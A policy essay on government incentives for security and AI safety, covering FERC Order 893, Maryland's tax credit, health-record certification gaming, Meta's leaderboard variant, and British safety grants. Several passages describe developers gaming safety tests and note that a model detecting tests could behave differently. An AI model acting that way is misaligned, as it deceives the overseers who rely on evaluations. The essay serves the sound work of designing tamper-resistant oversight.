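Suppose a utility spends $1 million on network monitoring, recovers the cost from customers evenly over five years, and earns 10% a year on the part they haven't yet paid. Customers pay $1.3 million in total, instead of $1 million at the start. Most of the extra $300,000 compensates the utility for waiting. At the outset, the arrangement is worth about $50,000 to the utility if raising money costs it 8% a year, and nothing if raising money costs it 10%.

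Even the $50,000 assumes that the whole expense counts. FERC noted that most of a utility's computing serves the entire company, so only part of the cost goes into the transmission rates that FERC regulates. The company usually calculates that part from its wage bill. If a tenth of the wages relate to transmission, the reward shrinks by nine tenths:

| Security spending | Value to the utility if all of it counts | Value if a tenth counts |
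|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 million a year for five years (later years not discounted) | $250,000 | $25,000 |

FERC estimates that an application costs $7,280 and each annual report $3,640, so an application and five reports cost about $25,500. The reward covers this paperwork in both cases if all of the spending counts. If only a tenth counts, the utility loses money in both, though only slightly when it spends $5 million. Legal fees and objections from customer groups could raise the cost further.

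FERC originally proposed a second reward, an extra two percentage points of profit on security equipment, but later dropped it. On $1 million of equipment that lasts five years, with half the money coming from shareholders, the bonus would have been worth about $30,000 before tax. The ITC companies, which own transmission lines, warned that in many cases even this would not justify the cost of applying. Willie Phillips, who was chairman by the time FERC dropped the bonus, had supported the original package as a commissioner and wrote that anything less would probably be too little to get utilities to act.

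Customer groups and several state regulators had opposed the bonus as too expensive. They pointed to large security programs, such as Duke Energy's $137 million investment. If all of that had qualified, the same arithmetic gives a bonus of about $4 million, which customers would have paid for equipment that Duke had reason to buy anyway. Both sides could be right, since the bonus was too small to interest a utility making one modest purchase but could still cost customers a lot if a large utility claimed it for a program already under way.

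Strict eligibility rules may also have discouraged some utilities. Danly complained that the rule shut out companies that sell electricity at market prices unless they switched entirely to rates based on their costs. FERC had estimated in 2019 that there were more than 2,500 such sellers. Other utilities may have disliked describing their defenses in a regulatory filing, although they could ask FERC to keep sensitive parts confidential.

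But strictness can't be the whole explanation. A utility that already belonged to CRISP could claim its future costs with a presumption in its favor, didn't have to show that its participation was new, and faced no five-year limit. Such utilities could have been paid for something they were already doing, yet nobody applied, probably because the money on offer was too little to justify the effort.

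Order 893 also lacked the features that had put rate recovery at the top of DHS's ranking ten years earlier. DHS had envisioned a price cap, which lets a company keep what it saves by finding a cheaper method. FERC instead pays a return on what the utility spends, so a utility earns less if it uses a cheaper method. DHS also liked rate recovery because it could provide money before a company had to pay for the work, while Order 893 makes the utility wait up to five years for money it could otherwise have recovered sooner. A legislator who knew only that experts had recommended "rate recovery" would have missed both differences.

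### Maryland's credit for local security products

Since 2018, Maryland has offered small businesses a tax credit worth half the price of cybersecurity products and services they buy from qualifying Maryland firms. A buyer must have fewer than 50 employees in the state and can claim up to $50,000 a year. Purchases from any one seller can earn at most $400,000 in credits a year, and the state caps the whole program at $4 million.

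Targeting small businesses makes sense. NSTAC notes that they may find security prohibitively expensive, whereas large companies with established security programs need a different kind of encouragement. A 50% discount is also large enough for a buyer to notice, unlike any incentive in Order 893.

Maryland pays when a small business buys cybersecurity from a local firm, partly because the state wants its security industry to grow. That may be a good aim for a state, but it makes the subsidy depend on where the seller is located rather than on whether the product is the one the buyer needs. A dentist's office might get half the price of an elaborate monitoring service from a Baltimore firm and nothing toward a cheaper password manager from California that would protect it better.

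A high rate also gives the buyer less reason to care about the price. Suppose a seller charges $100,000 for a product that normally sells for $60,000. After a $50,000 credit, the buyer still pays $10,000 less than the normal price. The seller gains an extra $40,000, and the state may get no more security for its money than the buyer would have bought on its own. The caps limit how much the state can lose this way, but officials couldn't detect the inflated price from an honest-looking invoice.

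The state can easily count the purchases, but many break-ins have little to do with missing products. In one case that NSTAC describes, American and British agencies warned in April 2023 that a Russian state-sponsored group was attacking poorly maintained network routers. The manufacturer had published a fix in 2017 and warned in 2018 that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Hackers got into control equipment at water utilities because it was connected to the internet with a weak or default password. Attackers got into Las Vegas casinos' systems by persuading help desk staff to reset login details.

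A purchase subsidy wouldn't have prevented these attacks unless the buyers had also changed what their staff did. Even a free fix can be costly to install, since someone has to test it and perhaps shut down a system for a few hours. A credit for the price of a product doesn't cover that cost. NSTAC also urged the government to publicize the free security services its agencies already provide, because too few companies use them. If many small businesses don't use a free scan for weaknesses, price can't be the only obstacle.

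A bill to enlarge Maryland's credit failed in 2026, but more money would not have changed what triggered the credit. For Order 893, by contrast, a bigger reward and less paperwork might have been enough to attract applicants, although with the same two-item list many of them would have been paid for things they were already doing or would soon have to do. Take-up shows only whether companies found a subsidy worth claiming.

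Maryland could instead pay for confirmed repairs. An outside tester would look for weaknesses in a small business's systems, the business would fix them, and the state would pay once the tester had confirmed the fixes. This would cover staff time as well as products, wherever the seller was located. But paying for every repair would give businesses less reason to prevent weaknesses in the first place. The state could reduce that problem by paying once for each business, up to a fixed amount, and by refusing to pay for the same weakness twice.

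## Paying for a passed test: the record of health record software

Eyal and Arbel's proposed credit for buyers of certified AI systems has a close precedent in American medicine. In 2009, before anyone had written the certification tests, Congress promised to pay doctors and hospitals for using certified electronic health records, the software that holds patients' charts, prescriptions and test results. The payments began in 2011. Hospitals adopted the software much faster as a result, but one of the largest vendors got its certificate by preparing for the exact questions in the test.

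### From the law to the first payment

The HITECH Act of February 2009 offered payments for the "meaningful use" of certified records and left officials to define "meaningful use" and "certified." The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the criteria for the software. NIST drafted the tests, and private certifying bodies ran them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two big public health insurance programs, defined meaningful use and paid the claims.

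| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | Congress passes the law |
| January 2010 | Officials publish the first certification criteria and propose rules for Stage 1 of meaningful use |
| February 2010 | NIST starts publishing draft tests |
| June 2010 | ONC sets up a temporary certification program |
| July 2010 | Officials settle the criteria and the Stage 1 rules |
| August 2010 | ONC approves the tests and names the first two certifying bodies |
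| January 2011 | Payments begin |
| September 2012 | Officials publish Stage 2 and a new edition of the criteria |
| 2015 | Medicare starts cutting payments to doctors and hospitals that don't comply |

ONC was in a hurry because doctors could not claim incentive payments until certified products existed. In *Establishment of the Temporary Certification Program for Health Information Technology* (2010), ONC told critics who thought the draft tests were too narrow and too far from conditions in a real clinic that the tests covered only the adopted criteria, which did not include usability. Other critics feared that some certifying bodies would offer "easier" tests than others, so ONC decided to approve all test procedures itself. That made certificates more comparable, but the scripts that certifiers later used were public and predictable.

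In Stage 1, doctors had to meet 15 core objectives, plus five from a menu of ten, and attest to this every year. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. By October 2018 the program had paid out $37.9 billion, according to CMS's *Combined Medicare And Medicaid Payments by State* (2018), and Medicaid payments could continue until 2021. About $7.2 billion of the $13.1 billion from Medicaid was for adopting, implementing or upgrading certified software, a first step that didn't require showing meaningful use.

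CMS relied on doctors to report whether they had met the requirements. In 2017 the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal auditor, estimated that CMS had wrongly paid about $729 million, out of roughly $6.1 billion, to doctors who had not met them.

### What the payments achieved

The best study of the program's effect, by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 that Congress left out, from 2008 to 2015, as Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

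Eligible hospitals therefore sped up by 11 points a year and the others by 3.2, and the study estimates the program's effect as the difference, about 8 points a year. By that estimate, a little more than half of the adoption in those years, or roughly 1,700 hospitals over five years, would not have happened without the program. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, so the government paid about $12.6 million for each hospital that would not otherwise have had electronic records by 2015.

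The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals were mostly psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, which may have had less use for the software. The eligible hospitals also knew that penalties were coming, so the estimate includes the effect of the expected penalties as well as the payments. But the gap is so large that the program must have made a substantial difference.

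The evidence on sharing records is weaker. The American Hospital Association (2016) summarized an earlier study in which eligible hospitals were more likely than ineligible ones to exchange health information electronically. Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein found in *Progress in Interoperability* (2017) that fewer than 30% of hospitals in 2015 could find, send and receive patients' records and integrate outside records into their own systems. Adler-Milstein and Jha themselves warned, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, that "real challenges remain" in interoperability and usability.

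David Classen and colleagues studied a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients into their own systems. They reported in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020) that the share of problems the systems caught rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. Nearly every hospital had certified software by 2018, but it still missed about a third of the problems. Hospitals configure the software themselves, so a vendor's certificate can't guarantee how it will behave on a particular ward. A certificate for an AI model would have the same limit, because businesses that build products on the model add their own instructions and tools.

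### Sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks sold one of the most widely used record systems in the country. To certify it under the 2014 edition of the criteria, the company had to use RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that gives each drug, formulation and dose its own code so that a pharmacy's computer can read a prescription accurately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* sets out what the company allegedly did:

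1. It read the public test scripts and identified the sixteen drugs that the certifying body would ask for.
2. It typed those sixteen codes directly into the software it was going to submit, and did not connect the software to the full RxNorm database.
3. It attested that it had implemented the vocabulary, and in July 2013 the certifying body approved the product.
4. In May 2015 the certifying body tested it again with the same sixteen drugs. The software still didn't send RxNorm codes to pharmacies, and it passed again.

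The company told the government that most customers had the required drug identifiers by August 2016, three years after certification. Until then the software used other identifiers, which sometimes didn't match the description of the drug on the prescription. The department also alleged that the software kept unreliable logs of what users did and sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions. The software could not export all of a practice's patient records at once, as the criteria required. One employee wrote that he didn't think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data", which would have helped customers move to a competitor.

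The certifying body missed all this in 2013. The case began with Brendan Delaney, who was installing the software for New York City at the Rikers Island jail when he noticed faults that he thought endangered patients. Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblower lawsuit against eClinicalWorks settles for $155 million* (2017), a statement by his lawyers, quotes him as saying that senior city health officials were indifferent. He left his city job in 2011 and sued the company in 2015. His complaint was about bugs, and he had left two years before the sixteen-drug test, so federal investigators probably discovered the typed-in codes themselves, with access to the company's internal messages.

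Delaney sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A company is liable if it knowingly causes someone else to make a false claim for public money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government can seek three times its losses plus penalties.

The doctors had made the false claims, but the government said they did so unknowingly and pursued the vendor. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* that the company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million, so the government could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer paid another $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks to customers who recommended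 the software, and no court ever ruled on the allegations.

Even this large settlement probably recovered only a small part of the money. By November 2016, 39,480 users of the software had attested to meaningful use, so the company and its employees paid less than $4,000 per user. A doctor could have received more than ten times that from Medicare.

### The developer's word

A later case against the same company took much longer and had a less clear outcome. For its 2015 edition, ONC dropped testing for some criteria and accepted the developer's own attestation. Three computer specialists who served medical practices in Georgia sued in 2018, alleging that security weaknesses made the company's certification false. In *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia cites one estimate that the government wrongly paid up to $388 million as a result.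 The company denied the allegations.

The company had also hired consultants to test its software, and they confirmed some of what the plaintiffs alleged. The company and its lawyers hid that work for years. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia (2026) sanctioned the company for the fourth time, and the judge called the concealment "a widespread, long-running cover-up".

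The parties settled mid-trial at the end of July, on confidential terms. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over widespread, long-running cover-up in Georgia case* (2026) reports that two of the country's biggest law firms then had to pay $2 million, and that the plaintiffs had incurred more than $1.5 million in costs fighting for the evidence. Outsiders still can't tell whether the software met the criteria. An AI developer that attests to its own safety could likewise commission tests and keep the bad results to itself, unless the subsidy's terms give officials a right to see every test it commissions.

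### A special model for a leaderboard

A company can also pass a test by submitting something other than its product. In *US-based EHR vendor hit with $31M fine in whistleblower lawsuit*, McCarty (2023) reports that another records vendor, NextGen, settled allegations that it had misrepresented its software and paid kickbacks. The Justice Department alleged that NextGen had obtained certification with the help of an auxiliary product built only to perform the test scripts.

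Meta did something similar in April 2025, though no public money was involved. It announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the version that anyone could download, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

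Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and it denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. After leaving the company, he told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Meta also privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025). Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and LMArena disputed some of the paper's other claims. Picking the best of many attempts raises a score even if no variant is better than the rest. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

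LMArena measures what people like rather than safety, but a developer could use the same methods on a safety test. It could train on the known questions, submit an unusually cautious version of its model, or try 27 times and report the best result. None of this requires falsifying a score, just as carmakers didn't falsify anything when they strengthened only the side of the car that was tested.

### Hidden questions

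The certifying body could have caught eClinicalWorks by choosing the drugs at random on the day of the test. Even if RxNorm had contained only 1,600 codes (it has far more), testing one random drug would have exposed the trick 99 times out of 100. Smaller gaps are harder to find. If a product lacked 5% of the codes, a test of sixteen random drugs would find a gap only 56% of the time, and the certifier would need 59 drugs to reach 95%.

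A measurement standard can include random questions. Assessors can follow the same published procedure, cover the same subjects and apply the same pass mark without asking the same questions. A developer would know what the test covered, which is fair, but couldn't prepare sixteen answers in advance.

For AI, this works best where there is a complete list. An inspector can pick employee accounts at random and check whether each one requires a hardware key to log in, or pick evaluation runs from a full log and ask to see the results. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could be dangerous, so for most safety evaluations experts would have to keep writing new questions, and they could easily miss a whole category.

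Keeping those questions secret is also difficult. A vendor learns nothing new from a test of drug codes, because the full list is public. But when an assessor sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them, so the questions may be useless for the next test. The assessor could run the model on separate computers, but that would create another copy of the weights that thieves could steal. And even if the questions stay secret, a model that can detect tests can change its behavior on a question it has never seen.

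### Checking the product in use

Checks on the product that customers receive would have caught all three companies. A pharmacy that received a few dozen prescriptions from eClinicalWorks users could have told the certifying body that the codes were missing. An assessor of AI models could anonymously open ordinary customer accounts, repeat a sample of the test and compare the answers. A large difference would suggest the developer had submitted a special version. Officials could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and later check it against the weights in use, though the developer could still change the filters and instructions around the model.

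This remedy should carry over well to common AI failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but it is much less useful for rare ones. If an assessor samples 3,000 conversations and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would have a million failures a day. No reasonable sample would find the one user in a hundred million who is getting help with a biological weapon. Assessors also can't use customer accounts to test models that a developer uses only inside the company.

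### Rewards for informers

Delaney's reward was about 19% of the settlement. Rewards like this should work at least as well in AI, because a developer's own staff know how many variants it tested and whether the training data included the test questions, and outsiders usually don't. The reward has to be large, since some AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year and would risk their careers.

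An American tax credit would lack most of this protection. The False Claims Act does not cover claims made under the tax code, so an employee who knew that a developer had lied to get a safety credit couldn't sue on the government's behalf. The IRS has its own whistleblower program, which can pay informers 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but the IRS decides whether to pursue the company. If the federal government paid the same money as a grant, the Act would apply. This is a strong reason to prefer grants for any subsidy that depends on a developer's statements about its tests.

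Informers' lawsuits are also slow. Six years passed between Delaney's departure from his city job and the settlement, and the Georgia case took eight. The prospect of a lawsuit may deter cheating, but officials couldn't rely on one to stop a dangerous model in time.

### Liability for false statements

Liability depends on whether a company has made a statement that a court can find false. eClinicalWorks had attested that its software used a particular vocabulary, and its own employees had written that it didn't. If a developer attests only that its model is "safe" or that it has "appropriate safeguards", the government will find it very hard to prove otherwise. Meta's announcement would also have been hard to challenge, because it did mention the experimental version.

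A subsidy could instead require a developer to attest to specific facts: that it tested the same version it sells, how many versions it tried, that it kept the test questions out of its training data, and that it handed over every result. A senior executive should sign, because other software companies probably noticed the founders' personal liability more than any other part of the eClinicalWorks settlement.

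This would also make recapture possible before any safety standard exists. A judge doesn't have to decide how safe a model is to find that a developer tested 27 versions and reported one. But a developer that tells the truth and passes a bad test would keep the money, however dangerous its model turned out to be.

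## Paying for selected projects: grants, prizes, purchases and awards

When no agreed test can score safety work, a government can rely on experts to choose which projects to fund. Britain has several such programs for AI safety, but they pay mainly universities and nonprofits, and some of their donors are AI companies.

### How a panel chooses

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, assessors judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The institute helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed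 the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

Unlike a tax inspector, a panel can reject a competent proposal because the work would happen anyway. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals to the institute's smaller Challenge Fund should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant will claim this, but an expert in the field has some chance of noticing when it isn't true.

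Selecting projects takes a lot of expert time. Suppose two people each took an hour to review every first application to the Alignment Project, and three reviewers each took five hours on every shortlisted one. That comes to about 3,100 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. If the 740 or so losing applicants each worked on their applications for two days, that adds another six working years. The people who can judge alignment research are mostly the people who can do it, so some of this time would otherwise go to safety research.

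Selection also causes delay. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the AI Security Institute set an application deadline of September 10, allowed one week for the first stage and promised decisions by November 19. It announced the awards the following February, though applicants may have heard sooner.

A funder short of reviewers may use AI to screen proposals. CRANE, a British research network, used an AI "triage" to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that academics objected and CRANE agreed to redo the review, so the triage did not save it that work.

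### Favoritism, safe choices and capture

Experts often disagree about which proposals are best. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 medical research proposals. On average, two scores for the same proposal were no closer than two scores for different proposals. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study provides little evidence about whether reviewers can spot a bad proposal, but it suggests that their ranking of good ones is close to random.

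Reviewers also tend to give unusual ideas lower scores, as Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). For example, a panel of interpretability researchers in 2023 would probably have preferred work on features to work on neurons, because most of the field did.

Favoritism can persist despite the usual rules against it. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied applications for Swedish medical fellowships. Applicants with a connection to a committee member got better scores than their records predicted, even though that member was not allowed to score them.

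The Alignment Project has connections of this kind. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is one of the 60 recipients. Another adviser works at Google DeepMind, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that a third, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. These overlaps are not evidence of a bad decision, and a field this small can hardly avoid them. Excluding everyone with a connection would also lose knowledge. Danielle Li found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that American medical reviewers favored work related to their own but were also better at judging it.

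Company donations are a harder problem, because a donor can influence a fund without intervening in any particular decision. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The institute that runs the fund also tests these companies' models. The institute could manage without their donations, since the government announced an extra £120 million for it in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But the same announcement included a biosecurity lab that will rely on up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

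### What governments pay for in late 2026

The table below lists the main British programs. The totals for the institute's two smaller programs come from BABL AI's *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks* and Cummings's *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (2026).

| Program | Money | Selection | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Two stages, with expert reviewers | 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics |
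| Challenge Fund | £5 million, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | Two stages, with help from institute staff | Universities and nonprofits |
| Systemic Safety Grants | About £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Competition | 20 projects on AI's effects on systems such as health care and power grids |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A program director with wide discretion | Largely university teams |
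| Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million before tax | No competition | The National Physical Laboratory |

Paying universities largely avoids relabelling, since a mathematics department has no chatbot development that it could describe as alignment research. But outsiders can't do some of the most useful work, such as securing a developer's servers. The Challenge Fund also limits its losses by paying monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones.

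The Alignment Project made its first awards only in February, so it is too early to judge its results. The government said then that a second round would open in the summer, but the AI Security Institute has since announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026. Researchers planning long projects therefore can't rely on grants, just as companies can't rely on a tax credit that Congress may halve.

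The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, used its discretion more boldly when it called off a grant competition in its Safeguarded AI program. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited bids by October 1 for an £18 million grant that would pay one organization to host a whole branch of the research. As the deadline approached, the program's director, David Dalrymple, realized he would probably pick nobody, because AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for to arrive anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that a colleague suggested stopping at once and the agency's chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the program's software tools instead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

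Dalrymple was asking whether the grant would buy additional work, and he could act on the answer within days. A ten-year tax credit would have kept paying regardless of the answer. But ARIA had already funded a handful of teams to develop full proposals, and other applicants had presumably worked for nothing. The same freedom to act quickly would also be risky in a program that paid AI companies, because lobbyists would have only a few people to persuade. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control.

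American grants have been smaller and more scattered. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million under a program on safe machine learning that the philanthropy Open Philanthropy helped to fund. A House bill, H.R. 6402, US Congress' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), would add a grant program at the National Academy of Sciences. The academy would consult industry and academics on guiding principles and send Congress a proposal and budget within a year. The proposal would have to explain how the academy would judge whether grantees had achieved what they promised. That requirement is sensible, but the bill names no sum. Kevin Kiley, who introduced it, had tried the same thing in US Congress' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2023). The last action on the new bill in LegiScan's *Legislative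 Research* is its referral to a committee on the day he introduced it.

Some Chinese local governments pay companies for passing a safety review. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator. Several cities and districts have offered one-time cash rewards for completing registration. These governments don't need expert panels, because the review has a pass mark. Under technical guidance from February 2024, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. But much of the test concerns forbidden content, including political content, and companies have to pass it before they can launch anyway, so the rewards probably do more to attract AI companies to a city than to make their models safer.

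### Paying for the missing measures

Britain is also paying for better ways to measure AI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology has contracted the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to run a new center until March 2030 (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The department held no competition because it saw no reasonable alternative. The center's aims include defining what is being measured and quantifying uncertainty, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, for an event on November 10. Most of the benchmarks in Bean's review gave no estimate of uncertainty when comparing models.

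NPL calls the center a cornerstone of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million, for research, pilots and prototypes of new ways to check AI systems. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that the government originally planned to open the fund to applications in the spring. If the fund pays for the whole contract, about 95% of its money has gone to NPL.

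The contract's performance targets are weak. They require at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. The center could meet them with a dozen papers and three workshops, even if no two laboratories ever agreed on a measurement. A better target would require two laboratories to apply the center's procedure to the same model independently and get results within a stated margin of each other.

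Other programs fund work on parts of the problem. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* is a competition for projects costing £500,000 to £750,000. In 2024, the US defense research agency DARPA announced AI Quantified, a program to find mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises support for AI verification (checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their models), with details to follow in the coming months.

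The case for funding safety measurement first is strong. It is useful to every developer and for every later subsidy, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. It is also cheap compared with subsidizing safety work directly. The British center will cost about $14 million over four years, while a 25% credit on Anthropic's estimated spending on safety computing would cost that much in about three weeks.

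But measures alone may not be enough. The cybersecurity framework of 2014 was ready on time, but officials still couldn't use it to tell how secure a company was. The British contract runs for more than twice as long as the 18-month scenario in Gan's model. Some measures also come from safety research, since a contest to find planted flaws makes sense only once researchers have tools for finding them. Measurement should get some of the first money, but a government that withheld all other grants until measurement succeeded would lose useful research.

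### Prizes and purchase commitments

With a prize, the funder states a target and pays whoever reaches it. It doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, and it pays nothing if everybody fails. The contestants take the financial risk. A team with a 20% chance of winning £5 million shouldn't spend more than £1 million trying, and a small team may not have £1 million. A large AI developer can afford to enter but may not think £5 million is worth its researchers' time.

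In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, contestants built AI systems to find and repair security flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software. The target was clear because judges had a list of the planted flaws and could test each repair. In the 2025 final, the systems found most of the planted flaws, along with 18 real ones, and the winning team received $4 million.

An advance purchase commitment, which ZEW compares to its milestone payments, fixes a price and a maximum quantity beforehand. The best-known example began in 2009, when donors put up $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The World Health Organization had specified what a suitable vaccine must do, and manufacturers earned the subsidy only on doses that countries wanted. That second condition is valuable when a specification is imperfect, because a product that meets it but is of no use to customers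 earns nothing. (The vaccines were already close to ready, so critics doubt that the money led to much new research.)

Arbel's example of government buying power is Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines. In July 2020 the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only after regulators had authorized the vaccine. No regulator could do the same for AI, but a funder could state a few narrower targets now:

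| Target | How judges would decide | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A server that protects model weights from hired attackers with a fixed budget and deadline | Put dummy weights on it and see whether the attackers get them | A foreign intelligence agency has more time and money |
| Network software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification | Run a program that checks the proof | The specification may leave out the attack that matters |
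| A method for finding hidden goals in a model | Plant some and keep the list secret | Accidental flaws may be harder to find |
| A safety test that other laboratories can reproduce and that doesn't just track capability | Repeat it, then compare the scores with general capability | The scores may be meaningless |

The second target resembles Dalrymple's leading idea for ARIA's tools, a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids. This target is unusually hard to game because a proof covers every case within the specification, not just those somebody tested.

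For the last target, the funder should also require the scores to predict some failure that users later report, such as AI agents deleting files without permission. Otherwise, a useless score could meet the target. For example, a score calculated from the letters in a model's name would be perfectly reproducible and would probably have little to do with capability.

A purchase commitment would suit the secure server best. The government could add a fixed sum to the price of the first 50 servers that withstand the attack, but pay it only when an AI developer buys and installs one. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for "aligned" or "honest" models. A prize for those would depend on what impressed the judges, so it would work like a grant paid after the work is done.

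Britain's new AI plan includes a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity companies. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists £15 million for an "AI challenge prize". How much the prize improves safety will depend on what it rewards.

### The government as a customer

Arbel also wants the US government to favor safer companies when it buys AI. Companies that demonstrated "safety leadership" would join an AI Safety Charter and get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. This would cost taxpayers little, but officials would have to decide which companies were leading, and METR's reviewers struggled to reach firm conclusions about even one company. Simpler compliance is also an odd reward, since a company admitted by mistake would then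 face fewer checks.

A government can also use its buying power against safeguards. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as proof that federal purchasing matters even to the leading labs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Other developers may conclude that insisting on limits will lose them federal business, and the same government would have trouble convincing them otherwise through a charter it ran.

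Specific contract terms would be more reliable than ranking companies. A department could refuse to buy a model unless outside evaluators had tested the version it was getting and published their results. Officials would then only have to check that this had happened.

Departments can also pay companies to develop something they need. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* describes a British scheme that does this, with early challenges in health care and more efficient AI computing. A department could set a similar challenge for security, though the government's purchase of cars with airbags suggests that other customers might not follow its example.

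### Medals and the limits of prestige

Arbel's cheapest proposal is a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal. Perhaps three organizations a year would receive it at the White House, provided they published some of their safety practices or tools. A public leaderboard would show which organizations solved recognized safety challenges first. Arbel argues that companies can game a tax credit but that prestige "cannot be reliably fabricated".

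The claim is hard to defend for leaderboards, since Meta took second place on one with a model it never released. It is more convincing for recognition by other researchers, who will try a published method and see whether it works. That takes years, so an annual medal would often come too early. If most medals went to the handful of leading developers, nearly all of them would soon have one, and customers might take it as proof that a product was safe. A medal for a particular method, awarded several years after publication, would be harder to game and less useful to a company that wanted publicity for this year's model.

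Arbel's evidence that honors change behavior comes from two older American programs. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987, carries no cash, and Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs. The economists Albert Link and John Scott produced that estimate in 2011 for NIST, which runs the award, by surveying recent applicants and comparing the estimated benefits with the cost of the program.

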